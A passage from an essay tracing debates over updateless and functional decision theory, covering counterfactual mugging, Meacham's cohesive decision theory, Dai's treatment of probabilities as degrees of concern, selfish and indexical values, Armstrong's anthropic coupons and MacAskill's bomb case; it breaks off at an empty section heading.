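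Eve gains half a unit by taking the first piece, whatever she does later. If she is going to accept infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her, and if she isn't, accepting it won't get her expelled. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all, gains 1 from the apple, loses 10 and ends up at −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in the garden.

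Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed the harm to Eve on her inability to bind herself, not on her decision theory. They pointed out that the theory would let her bind herself to a finite number of pieces if she could. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. By this principle, someone who refuses to pay Omega on tails has made no mistake, even if she would gladly have committed herself to paying, because she was unable to make a useful commitment.

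Meacham rejects the principle. Someone who can bind herself has more options than someone who can't, so the two face different decision problems, and a good result in one does not excuse a bad result in the other. He compares this to a well-known case in which a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is already waiting in the city where it expects him. A man with a randomizing device whose results Death can't predict would have an even chance of surviving, but that doesn't help a man without one.

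Meacham accepts that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But Eve could avoid her bad result by following a different rule.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham's own rule tells an agent to act as though she had been able to commit herself from the start. It scores each comprehensive strategy, meaning a plan for every decision problem that the agent could ever face, as follows:

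CoEU(strategy) = Σ (initial probability of *w*, given the strategy) × (initial utility of *w*)

The agent then does what the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of her. The rule is very close to UDT1.1 and probably predates every version of Dai's theory, since Meacham's draft is dated 20 May 2009. Like Dai, Meacham stresses that his rule doesn't waste evidence. He defines a decision problem to include the agent's current beliefs, so a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief.

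He is more specific than Dai about where the original probabilities come from. He prefers to use the beliefs the agent ought to have if she had no evidence at all, because he sees no good reason to give such authority to the first beliefs she ever had. This also suits Nesov's version of Omega's game, where the agent had never heard of Omega before the toss and so had no earlier opinion to use.

Meacham also explains when a theory can be excused for failing to recommend itself. Someone who has seen a coin land heads, but knows that she will forget it, may want her later self to bet on heads regardless of what she then believes. Someone who values happiness now, but expects to care only about money later, may want to stop her later self from acting on its new values. A third person's best policy is to go to the bar and stay sober, but she should stay at home because she knows that she would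 give in and drink. The decision theory is not to blame in these cases, because the agent expects to forget what she knows, change her values or give in to temptation. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents who update correctly, whose values stay the same and who are almost certain to follow their decision theory.

He finds that even under those conditions, causal decision theory fails to recommend itself in Eve's case, and evidential decision theory fails to recommend itself in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He counts this against both standard theories, though he allows that one of them might still be the best theory overall.

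### From a good commitment to a free choice

Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle also counts against the strategic argument. If binding changes the decision problem, then being right to bind yourself to pay doesn't show that you would be right to pay when nothing binds you. Binding yourself removes your choice on tails. If you haven't bound yourself, you can still keep your $100, and you need a reason to pay.

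Critics ask why an agent should act on her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. Meacham replies that they beg the question if they assume that the reasonable act is the one that maximises expected utility by her current beliefs. He thinks we are justified in accepting his rule to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. The argument for paying Omega then depends on how convincing that advice is in each case.

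Eve's case makes the rule look good. If she follows it and stops in time, she gets most of an apple and stays in the garden, while her updateful counterpart is expelled. She is better off in the actual world, and she can see this afterwards.

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which you can see what is in both boxes before you choose, is much more like Omega's game. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. People who always take only the box meant for the million average $990,000, and people who always take both average $11,000. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, you should therefore take one box whatever you see. But about one time in a hundred, a person who follows this advice finds that box empty and leaves with nothing when she could have had $1,000. Meacham himself lists this advice among the counterintuitive consequences of his rule, along with the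 advice that the woman with the drinking problem go to the bar.

Wolfgang Schwarz takes the opposite side on the transparent boxes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his review of a later theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He considers it rational to take both boxes because doing so guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who takes only one leaves with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. Schwarz can agree that taking one box is the more profitable pattern and still deny that this makes it the rational choice for someone standing in front of the boxes.

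Dai's framing makes this gap hard to see because he asks what the program S should be, and a program that pays on tails is plainly a good one to write. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* made the link to design explicit by proposing that an AI should do whatever its creator would want. The creator imagines a table listing the best output for every possible input, and the AI returns the entry for the input it receives. Someone nicknamed this "pass the buck" decision theory.

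The nickname fits because the result depends on what the creator knows. A creator who writes the table before the toss will enter "pay" for tails, but an updateful creator who has already seen tails and cares only about this one game will enter "refuse". The table records the best policy from its author's perspective, and the agent still needs a reason to adopt that perspective. People have no programmer, so they can't appeal to a creator unless they treat their earlier selves as one.

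*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* comes close to doing that. It suggests keeping the recommendations of theories like UDT but explaining them by something outside decision theory, such as cooperation with one's past self. This usefully makes explicit the extra principle that the strategic argument needs. It also means that an agent who feels no obligation to cooperate with her past self can refuse to pay without miscalculating.

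### What the fixed utility function assumes

Anna, who pays Omega because payers do better on average, could adopt Dai's formula unchanged. The formula assumes that an agent keeps valuing outcomes in every branch, including those it has ruled out. It otherwise appears neutral about what the agent wants, since U can measure a miser's savings or a philanthropist's good works.

An agent could keep its original probabilities, as UDT requires, but stop caring what happens on heads once it sees tails. It would then give the $10,000 a value of zero, so it would score paying at 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50 and refusing at 0, and it would refuse. Making an agent pay therefore requires keeping both its probabilities and its values fixed after the observation. The formula keeps the values fixed by using the same function U before and after.

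Anna can reply that a fixed utility function is normal, since learning that the coin landed tails gives you no reason to change your mind about how good it would have been to receive $10,000. That is true, but the formula also multiplies the $10,000 by one half. Before the toss, this allows for the chance that the money won't come. After tails, the agent knows that it won't come, yet the formula still includes $5,000 in favour of paying. If this figure only measures how good the policy looked before the toss, Anna still has to explain why the agent should act on it now. If it measures how much the heads branch matters to the agent now, Anna is paying for the same reason as Beth.

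Dai's wording leans towards Beth's view. He describes the worlds in the calculation as programs that the algorithm "cares about", and he introduces the probabilities as part of a way to represent the algorithm's preferences. This is close to the later idea that the probabilities measure how much the algorithm cares about each world. He also allows that we might have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not they physically exist.

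The premise that a good way of deciding never recommends its own replacement runs into the same difficulty. Meacham does not fault a decision theory when an agent wants to bind herself because she expects her values to change. An agent that will stop caring about heads when it sees tails is in that position before the toss, since it wants to rewrite itself to protect something it values now but will not value later. On Meacham's terms, then, this is no fault in its way of deciding. To call it a fault, Anna would have to say that the agent ought to go on caring about heads after seeing tails, but on the preference reading an agent must already have that concern before it makes sense to pay.

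## 2009–2014: probabilities as degrees of concern, and the problem of selfish values

An agent that stops caring about the heads world once it sees tails refuses to pay Omega, and so does an agent that updates its probabilities in the ordinary way. A little algebra shows that the two would also make the same choice in any other decision.

### Learning that it is tails, or ceasing to care about heads

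Suppose an agent makes an observation E. If it updates, it gives probability zero to every world where it would not have observed E. It then divides the probability of each remaining world by P(E), their combined probability, so that the new numbers add up to one. Its score for a policy π is now

Σ [P(*w*) ÷ P(E)] × U(outcome of π in *w*), counting only the worlds where it observes E.

A second agent leaves its probabilities alone and changes its values. After observing E, it treats everything that happens in the other worlds as worth zero. Its score for the same policy is

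Σ P(*w*) × U(outcome of π in *w*), again counting only the worlds where it observes E.

For every policy, the second score is the first multiplied by P(E), so the same policy is best for both agents. The second agent could also value every outcome in the other worlds at 1,000 instead of zero without changing which policy is best, because it would still be indifferent among those outcomes.

A small change to Omega's game illustrates both calculations. You have seen tails, and there is a one in four chance that your $100 is counterfeit, in which case handing it over costs you nothing.

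| World | Original probability | Probability after seeing tails | Value of paying | Value of paying if heads no longer matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 | +10,000 | 0 |
| Tails, real money | 3/8 | 3/4 | −100 | −100 |
| Tails, counterfeit | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that updates gives paying a score of 3/4 × (−100) = −75. The agent that has stopped caring about heads gives it a score of 3/8 × (−100) = −37.50, half as much because tails had a probability of one half. Both refuse to pay. A UDT agent keeps its original probabilities and values, so it gives paying a score of 5,000 − 37.50 = 4,962.50 and pays.

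"I learned it was tails" and "I stopped caring about heads" therefore describe the same behaviour, so nothing a person does can show which is true. Beth, who pays out of concern for her counterfactual self, can say that someone who refuses to pay has stopped caring about his. He will reply that he would like $10,000 as much as ever but knows he won't get it.

Bets can't show whether a person thinks one branch is more probable or cares more about it. The usual way to measure her beliefs is to find the odds at which she will just agree to bet. Suppose she will risk losing $2 on tails to win $1 on heads, but won't accept anything worse. She may think heads has a probability of two thirds, or she may think the coin is fair but care twice as much about a dollar in the heads branch. To infer her beliefs from the bet, we have to assume that a dollar matters equally to her in both branches, which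 is the point in dispute.

Mistaken observations won't distinguish the two agents either. In bad light, a coin that landed heads might look like tails. Both agents discard worlds according to what they would have *seen* there, so both keep the worlds where a heads coin looked like tails, and in the same proportions. They will therefore be equally willing to pay for a second look.

An economist debating Dai on LessWrong agreed that many combinations of probabilities and values lead to the same choices, but thought there was a natural way to choose among them. On this view, beliefs are about the world and values are about the agent, so if someone's choices change because she has learned something about the world, we should attribute the change to her probabilities. Dai was not sure the distinction was that clear, because two people with different genes may start with different beliefs about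 the same world. He suspected that the line between the objective and the subjective belongs somewhere else, though he admitted this was only a vague idea.

The economist's rule fits the refuser well. He learned something by seeing the coin, so we should say that his beliefs changed and his values didn't. The rule fits Anna less well because it requires every number to be either a belief or a value. The one half that a UDT agent still gives heads after seeing tails then has to count as a value, which makes Anna's reason for paying the same as Beth's.

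### Four things a probability could be

Dai had already considered the idea that probabilities are part of an agent's values. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), he treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and asks what the weights mean. He had held or considered four answers.

| Which possible worlds are real | What the weight on a world means | Dai's difficulty with it |
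|---|---|---|
| Only one | How likely it is to be the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless |
| All of them | How likely I am to be in it | Before observing anything I have no reason to favour one world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| All, but some more than others | How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
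| All of them | How much I care about it | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about |

An updateless agent's original weights on possible worlds are supposed to describe an agent that has observed nothing, but any particular set of weights contains some information. One popular proposal gives more weight to worlds that a short computer program could generate. However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to prefer one language. Dai also considers whether evolution could have supplied the weights. He answers that evolution is trustworthy here only to the extent that it resembles a long process of updating, which would itself have needed starting weights.

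He leans towards the last reading because arbitrariness is least of a problem there, since people can care about whatever they like but need grounds for their beliefs. The disadvantage, he adds, is that explaining where the weights come from becomes another hard problem about values and may never be solved.

A reader objected that this made reality a matter of taste. If there is no fact about which world is real, why not care only about worlds where everything turns out well? Dai replied that people don't in fact care only about those worlds, and that giving up on the others would be like "satisfying" your values by declaring everything infinitely good. He then asked the reader to imagine having conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real and that you must decide according to which you care about more. Would you put all your money into lottery tickets? If you would carry on much as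 before, you already care more about orderly worlds.

The reader called this a good point but was still uneasy. When he was younger, he had tried wishing for things and found that it didn't work. He seemed to have learned from this what kind of world he was in, rather than what kind he preferred. His unease is reasonable, because although Dai's test shows that the caring interpretation doesn't change how a sensible person acts, any interpretation that leads to the same choices will pass it, including the one in which only a single world is real.

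The mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further in 2014. He accepted that every mathematically describable world exists, but denied that any of them exists more or is more likely than another. He argued this through a conversation about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One speaker hears that creatures have evolved in a simulation of the grid and hopes they survive a coming disaster. He still hopes so after hearing that the simulation has been cancelled, because the rules still determine what would happen. He hopes much less once he learns that the rules take millions of bits to write down, because he thinks interesting lives matter more when they arise from simple beginnings.

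The speaker prepares for simple worlds because his actions matter more to him there. He never says that these worlds are more likely, but he asks how this differs from expecting them. When his friend asks whether it is a remarkable coincidence that they live in a simple world, he replies that calling it remarkable presupposes some measure of how likely different worlds are, and his only such measure is how much he cares about them.

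Dai was uncomfortable with caring less about people because of the physics of their world, and suggested a fairer way to get the same weights. He considered every infinite string of zeros and ones and treated each as a program. If a world's program is *n* digits long, the computer ignores any digits after that, so the world appears in 1/2ⁿ of the strings. A world whose laws take ten more digits to state appears about a thousandth as often. One can then care about everybody equally and say there are more copies of people in simple worlds. Garrabrant used a similar calculation but rejected the phrase "more copies", because counting copies among infinitely many strings already requires a way of weighting them.

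### What these worlds do for Beth

If all possible worlds are real, the person Beth cares about exists, which removes the reason her concern looked strange at the start. This holds even though Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of the worlds of quantum mechanics. A history in which the coin lands heads is still consistent, and Dai's list includes every consistent world.

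If Omega uses a logical coin, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi, the counterfactual self who gets paid does not exist. If the digit is odd, it is odd in every possible world, so there is no world in which Omega found it even and paid out. One of Dai's readers made this point in 2011 about attempts to make an agent pay by teaching it to value a multiverse. Someone who pays when Omega uses a digit of pi must care about a situation that could not have come about, or have some other reason to pay.

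*SUDT* (2014), which sets out a simplified version of UDT, tries to keep such questions out of the theory by arguing that the updateless answer is correct whether or not merely possible people, whom no physical process ever creates, have experiences. Beth could then want things to go well on heads without the doubtful belief that anyone feels anything there, just as Garrabrant's speaker does with his cancelled simulation. This doesn't settle whether she *should* want it, and the arithmetic gives a person who doesn't want it no reason to start.

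It is also unclear how such wide concern could have arisen. Another reader pointed out to Garrabrant that living things are adapted to their own environment, and that a creature shaped by one world has no use for values that cover all of them. Garrabrant answered that the extra concern is harmless because his actions don't change worlds he isn't in, so caring about them never leads him to act differently. That is true of the Game of Life but not of Omega's game, where a person who still cares about heads loses $100 that a person with narrower concern keeps.

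### How much concern is enough

If concern comes in degrees, an agent that sees tails might lose only some of its concern for heads. Let *k* be how much Beth values a dollar for her counterfactual self relative to a dollar for herself. At *k* = 0 she decides like an updateful agent, and at *k* = 1 she follows the ex ante rule. She pays the $100 when *k* times the prize exceeds $100, so Nesov's prize requires a *k* above 0.01, and smaller prizes require a higher *k*. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any of these authors.

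| Prize on heads | Paying is right if *k* is above | Average gain from paying, ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01 | +$4,950 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 | +$450 |
| $150 | 0.67 | +$25 |
| $110 | 0.91 | +$5 |
| $90 | 1.11 | −$5 |

Nesov's prize is $10,000, so even someone with one fiftieth of the usual concern for her counterfactual self would pay. Paying in his version is therefore weak evidence that a person is updateless. A prize of $150 is a much better test. The ex ante rule favours paying for any prize above $100, so Anna pays, but Beth pays only if she cares about the other branch at least two thirds as much as her own.

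Partial concern can also make a person break her earlier plans. Someone who cares equally about both branches before the toss would gladly commit to paying $100 on tails in return for $150 on heads. If *k* falls to one half when she sees tails, the prize is then worth only $75 to her, so she keeps her $100. The same happens for every prize between $100 and $200.

An agent might instead have always counted a dollar on heads as worth half a dollar on tails. If heads pays $150, she refuses after the toss, but she would not have committed herself before it either, since the policy scored 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 100 = −12.50. She never breaks a plan and has no wish to change her own preferences. She would also bet beforehand as though tails were twice as likely as heads. Dai's formula allows her preferences, because an agent can care about different worlds to any degree as long as those degrees stay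 fixed. An updateless agent can't let its concern shift with what it sees, and ordinary selfishness seems to shift in that way.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Most people care more about themselves than about others. Dai took up the question of how that is possible in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). It sounds like an odd thing to ask, but a utility function of the kind UDT uses takes a whole world and returns a number. To favour you, it needs some way of picking you out from everyone else in that world, and nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his head. Dai found three designs that would produce selfish behaviour:

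1. **Perception.** The agent values only what it perceives. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and tries to maximise the rewards it receives.
2. **Description.** The agent values states of the world, and its values never change. When its designer creates it, they include a detailed description of the agent, and it favours whoever fits.
3. **Narrowing.** The agent values states of the world but its values change. It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

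The perception agent refuses to pay Omega. Dai shows this with a straightforward calculation for a simplified AIXI that considers two environments, one for heads and one for tails, and gives each a probability of one half. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it assigns all its probability to the tails environment, where paying only reduces its reward. Some readers doubted that the full AIXI would behave this way, because it considers only environments that a computer could run, and none of these can contain AIXI itself, which no computer could run.

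The narrowing agent also refuses. It keeps its original probabilities, as UDT requires, but it stops caring about the person who saw heads, because that person hasn't observed tails. Its design corresponds to the last column of the table about the counterfeit money.

The description agent pays. Its designer wrote the description before the toss, so the description fits you equally well whether you see heads or tails. The agent wants whoever fits it to be rich in all the worlds it considers, so it trades $100 in one for $10,000 in another. It doesn't care about other people at all. Beth can therefore have her reason for paying and still be as selfish as anyone, provided that the self she favours includes the one who saw heads.

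Dai thinks people can't start out with the description design, because they don't have the description it requires. One commenter replied that a person needs only a way of *pointing* at himself. A computer can find data by its position in memory without storing a description of the data, and this still works if you move the computer to another room. That seems right when there is only one computer, but if you duplicate it and then change the files on one machine, the same stored position leads to different data on each. Similarly, if a person who identifies himself by pointing is duplicated, the same way of pointing picks out a different person for each copy.

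Dai used such duplication to answer a reader who thought that counterfactual mugging might have no right answer, so the perception agent's refusal to pay Omega was no great objection to it. Suppose you are about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. You are selfish, but both copies will continue your life, so beforehand you want the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units. If you think you are equally likely to become either copy, that policy is worth 1 unit to you on average, and the alternative is worth half a unit. After the copying, the chooser is still selfish but now regards the other copy as a different person, so it takes the 1 unit. You can foresee this, so you would prefer to turn yourself into some other kind of agent before being copied.

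Both copies in this case are real. Someone who refuses to pay in Omega's game can say that no one will receive the $10,000, but here the other copy is down the corridor and would have received 2 units. The copies differ only in whom each now means by "me". Philosophers call preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now" indexical, and what such preferences favour depends on who and where one is. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano also used copies to argue that updateful and updateless agents differ only in their preferences.

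### Freezing one's values or rewinding them

An agent with narrowing values can foresee that it will care about less and less, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself if it can. According to its current values, its best option is to become a description agent with a fixed copy of those values, a change Dai calls freezing.

Dai thinks a person might reach another conclusion. People judge their way of making decisions partly by its own standards, but they also ask whether it is *right*, by a standard that Dai admits is mysterious. Someone who asks this may come to think that letting observations change her values was a mistake from the beginning, and that she should undo it by returning to the values she had before.

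The two remedies lead to different choices when Omega asks for the $100. If you freeze your values after seeing tails, you have already stopped caring about the heads branch, so you keep the $100 this time and pay only in later games. If you rewind your values to before the toss, you care about the heads branch again and pay now. The narrowing agent has a strategic reason to freeze its values, since that serves what it now wants, but no such reason to rewind them, because after tails it sees nothing in the heads branch worth $100.

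Rewinding also has no obvious place to stop. The narrowing agent began by caring about everyone and became selfish one observation at a time. If it undoes its observation of the coin, it may as well undo its observation that it is this person in this town. Once it has undone them all, it is no longer selfish. Anyone who pays Omega because her values should never have narrowed has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't commit her to valuing strangers as much as herself.

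Dai also mentions the option of keeping one's "irrational" way of deciding, perhaps because one would not want to think in too alien a way, but he draws no conclusion. The economist who had debated beliefs and values with him would have found less to regret, since he considered a conflict between your present and future selves unfortunate but no more irrational than a conflict between two people. He asked whether you should treat your future selves as slaves to be moulded to your present wishes. Dai thought that even someone who is kind to her future selves could find compromise values that left all of them better off. That works if they agree before their interests diverge, but the copy holding the 1 unit has nothing further to gain from a compromise.

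Dai later wrote that he was no longer sure UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly. He said it is hard to insist that UDT must be right, especially about that problem, until we know whether selfishness is a mistake and how to correct it.

### Armstrong's coupons

If copies can disagree about what "me" means, how much do their bets depend on it? Stuart Armstrong (2011), a researcher at Oxford, proposed a version of UDT for people who may have copies. The revised paper, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), works through a case in which a machine tosses a fair coin, then creates one person if it lands heads or two identical people if it lands tails, each in a separate, identical room. Without knowing how the coin landed, each person may buy a coupon that pays £1 if it was tails. What is the most she should pay?

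Call the price *x*. Since the two people on tails are identical, they will both buy or both decline. Someone who cares about the total welfare of everyone in her situation counts one loss on heads and two gains on tails, so buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

and she buys at any price below £2/3. Someone who cares about *average* welfare counts the gain on tails once, because two people who each gain 1 − *x* have an average gain of 1 − *x*. For her, buying is worth

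½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she stops at £1/2.

A selfish person could care in either of two ways. Suppose the two people are Jack and Roger, and on heads the machine is equally likely to create either one. Jack might care only about worlds that contain Jack, or he might also regard whoever wakes up alone on heads as himself, since that person would be exactly like him.

| | Probability | Selfish about this body | Selfish about whoever is just like me |
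|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value for Jack | | ½ − ¾*x* | ½ − *x* |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 |

Philosophers had long disagreed about whether people in such situations should give tails a probability of one half or two thirds, and these are the prices the two camps would pay. Armstrong derives both prices without taking a side. He gives tails a probability of one half throughout, and the price depends on whom the buyer cares about. He concludes that arguments about the correct probability had largely been unspoken disagreements about values.

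This comes closer than anything else in the period to demonstrating the preference reading. The column for Jack's body contains the algebra from the start of this history. Jack could use the fact that he exists to rule out the world with only Roger in it. The probability of tails would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and the coupon would be worth 2/3 − *x*. Armstrong's Jack instead keeps that world in the calculation and gives it a value of zero. His total, ½ − ¾*x*, is three quarters of 2/3 − *x* because he had a three in four chance of existing, so the highest price he would pay is 2/3 under either method.

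Part of this need not trouble Anna, because strategists have always allowed that what you should do depends on what you want, and Armstrong changes the wants but not the method. He also presents his theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, and says he isn't claiming it is the ideal decision theory. But the case raises another problem for her, because nobody exists before the toss. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014) observes that you usually find the updateless answer by asking what you would have committed to in advance, and that this doesn't help people the machine has just created. Armstrong responds with the principle that a problem's history shouldn't matter, so the new people should choose as they would if they had come from one earlier person who could plan for them. This is plausible for people who care about each other's welfare. For people who share only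 their looks, it means treating them as one person, which a selfish Jack may well reject.

That same post argued for the £2/3 price, whereas Armstrong had originally held that selfish people should pay at most £1/2. Later in 2014, he decided that both were right. He wrote that ordinary selfishness is a rule for a life with one body and one future, and in such a life the two kinds of selfishness always agree. They differ only about the world where Roger exists alone. No fact about Jack settles which is the true extension of ordinary selfishness, so the question of what "the" selfish agent would do is badly posed.

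One reader thought that the £1/2 buyer was worse off than this suggests. He declines a coupon offered at 55 pence. If he is told that he is Jack, he would pay up to £2/3, because the world with only Roger in it is ruled out. If he is told that he is Roger, he would also pay up to £2/3. So he turns down a coupon that he knows he would want whichever he turned out to be. Armstrong answered that the oddity comes from letting the buyer forget that Jack and Roger decide together, and that the £2/3 buyer faces a similar puzzle when offered something both copies enjoy, such as a film. The reader wasn't satisfied. He said that someone who pays Omega on tails at least gains in the other branch, but here both Jack and Roger lose by refusing the coupon.

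Armstrong explains in evolutionary terms why selfishness is hard to extend. Genes do well if the body that carries them looks after its own future, and until now a body has had only one future to look after. He also notes that most kinds of selfishness are unstable. If an agent values all its future copies but each copy will value only itself, the agent can expect the copies to become rivals and would like to change them beforehand.

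An agent that values all its copies equally avoids this problem. So does a selfish agent that regards itself at each moment as a separate person and doesn't value any of the others. It will soon walk off a cliff, but that isn't bad by its own standards, and it doesn't want to be different. Such an agent poses a difficulty for the view that every agent has reason to become updateless, because arguments that start from what an agent would want its later selves to do don't apply to one that doesn't care what happens to them.

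### Preferences that say "me"

In 2023, Dai returned to selfishness in a list of problems that UDT had left open. He wrote that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT "solves" this by assuming that the agent has none. The assumption is built into UDT's utility function, which takes a complete world as input, with no indication of where the agent is in it. The function therefore can't express a preference for *my* copy over the other one. It can favour the copy in the left-hand room, but then both copies will favour that one.

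That same year, a defender of an updateless theory objected that a decision theory has no values of its own. Values come from the utility function, which the theory takes as given. He pointed to a prisoners' dilemma between exact duplicates, each of whom wants only to shorten his own sentence. Each cooperates because the other is bound to do the same, even though neither cares about the other. The example shows that some of what these theories recommend doesn't depend on concern for copies. But each duplicate benefits from his own cooperation, whereas someone who has seen tails, or the copy with 1 unit on offer, gains nothing by making the sacrifice. Dai thought that in those cases the difference in values did explain much of why people find UDT counterintuitive.

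Another researcher thought the selfish copies were at fault and UDT was right to leave them out. She argued that it always makes sense to commit beforehand to valuing your copies equally, so someone who ends up favouring one of them has failed to be rational, much like someone who plans to save money and then spends it. She thought the copies should settle such disputes among themselves until they act as one coherent agent. This repeats the strategic argument, and it leaves open why a copy that wakes up without such a commitment should behave as if it had made one.

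A shorter reply to Dai was that non-indexical values, those without any "me" in them, are not reflectively consistent either if the agent updates. Suppose a philanthropist wants as many children vaccinated as possible and doesn't mind who they are, where they live or who gets the credit. Omega offers her the usual game with vaccinations in place of dollars. On tails, it asks her to give up 100 vaccinations, and on heads, it provides 10,000 more if she would have agreed on tails. Before the toss, she wishes she were the kind of agent who would agree, and she would bind herself to do so. After tails, she updates, sees that agreeing would deprive 100 children of vaccinations and help no one, and refuses.

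Beth can answer that the philanthropist's values contain a hidden indexical. The philanthropist wants children vaccinated in the *actual* world, and if all possible worlds are equally real, then "actual" means "the one I am in", just as "here" means "the place I am in". On this view, her concern narrowed when she saw the coin, just as a copy's does when it finds out which copy it is. Anyone who thinks that only one world is real will say that "actual" refers to what happened and hides no preference. Anna may well prefer this reply, since it keeps her position distinct from Beth's. But then the philanthropist refuses because 100 real children would miss their vaccinations and nobody would gain, and Anna has to persuade her to agree anyway.

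## From 2019: games in which ignoring the other branch always costs money

The philanthropist who won't give up 100 vaccinations and the miser who won't give up $100 both refuse Omega because nobody in their branch would gain. In December 2019 Chris Leong, who wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, asked what was wrong with that reason. He was inclined to pay but thought the usual arguments for paying failed.

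### Leong's challenge

Leong described an agent that cares about another version of itself only if, for all it knows, it might be that version. Before it sees the coin, it cares about both branches. Once it sees tails, it knows it isn't the version that saw heads, so it no longer cares what that version receives. These values seemed consistent to him. He argued that we can imagine an agent that enjoys being hit on the head with a hammer, so we should be able to imagine this one.

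He also thought the argument that payers do better on average was circular. That average includes a world you know you are not in, so it gives you no reason to pay unless you have some independent reason to care about that world.

Acting as if you had committed yourself beforehand didn't give you a reason to pay either. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box discovers that she was effectively committed all along, and she gets the million. After tails, you would rather discover that you were never committed, and if you refuse, you discover that you weren't. Leong also considered paying as a hedge. If there is a one in fifty chance that the case for refusing is mistaken, the $10,000 prize is worth $200 in expectation, which is more than the cost of paying. That may be good advice for someone who really meets Omega, but it doesn't settle whether the case for refusing is mistaken.

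One reader answered that anyone discussing the problem is already thinking ahead. The reader argued that we study decision theory to guide later choices, and since later coins could land either way, we should want our later selves to pay. Leong agreed about later coins, but he was asking about somebody who had made no plans and had just seen tails. The reader allowed that such a person might reasonably refuse a few times while still learning how to decide, as long as she didn't refuse forever. But Omega asks only once in Nesov's game, so the reader had conceded the case Leong was asking about.

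### MacAskill's principle of guaranteed payoffs

Three months earlier, the philosopher William MacAskill had turned the refuser's position into a general principle in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Yudkowsky and Soares had proposed functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent chooses as though it were settling what its decision procedure does wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's simulation.

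Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each option would give you, you should take the option that gives you the most. The principle implies that you should refuse Omega after tails.

In his main example, you are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs you $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put a bomb on the left only if she foresaw that you would take the right-hand box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she foresaw you taking the right-hand box, so the bomb is on the left.

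FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb. Someone who would take it even on seeing the bomb will almost certainly never see one, because the predictor will foresee her choice and leave the box empty. Her policy saves her $100 nearly every time, and it is worthwhile ex ante as long as burning to death is less bad for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, since she can see the bomb and knows what it will do.

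Abram Demski, who defended the recommendation in the discussion, compared MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that it was irrational to bet. He also argued that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the cases this allows, which here include a vast number where the left-hand box is empty.

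The comparison with gambling leaves out that a gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still choose the other box. Another reader suggested a bet in which the loser does have a choice. A good predictor tosses a coin with you and stakes $2 against your $1. If you lose, you can pay up or back out. If you win, the predictor pays only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. Someone who pays after losing therefore has an expected gain of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents a toss. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out when she loses, so she collects nothing when she wins.

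MacAskill answers such cases by judging acts and people separately. He thinks that in a prisoners' dilemma betrayal may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can tell what you are like. He could likewise say that it is good to be someone who pays her losing bets but wrong to pay one. Parfit said much the same about the traveller in the desert. MacAskill also doubts that we should judge a decision theory by how its followers do in worlds they are not in. He adds that CDT and EDT could do well by that standard too, depending on which worlds we pick.

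Part of the disagreement about the bomb was about what the person wants. A commenter pointed out that if the simulated person also sees a bomb, the real one can't tell which of the two she is. If she cares only about whichever one she is, she takes the right-hand box. The left-hand box will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. UDT can't give her this advice, because its utility function can't refer to "me". Someone objected that even this selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to the left-hand box before opening her eyes. The reply was that she had not done so, and that it was hard to see what to say to her unless someone could show that her values were wrong.

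The argument continued in 2026, when *Functional Decision Theory*, an essay attacking the theory of that name, called the theory's recommendations extremely implausible on their face and referred readers to MacAskill. A post from the following month, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, used a version of the bomb case to introduce its idea of cooperating with one's past self.

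### Asking on both sides of the coin

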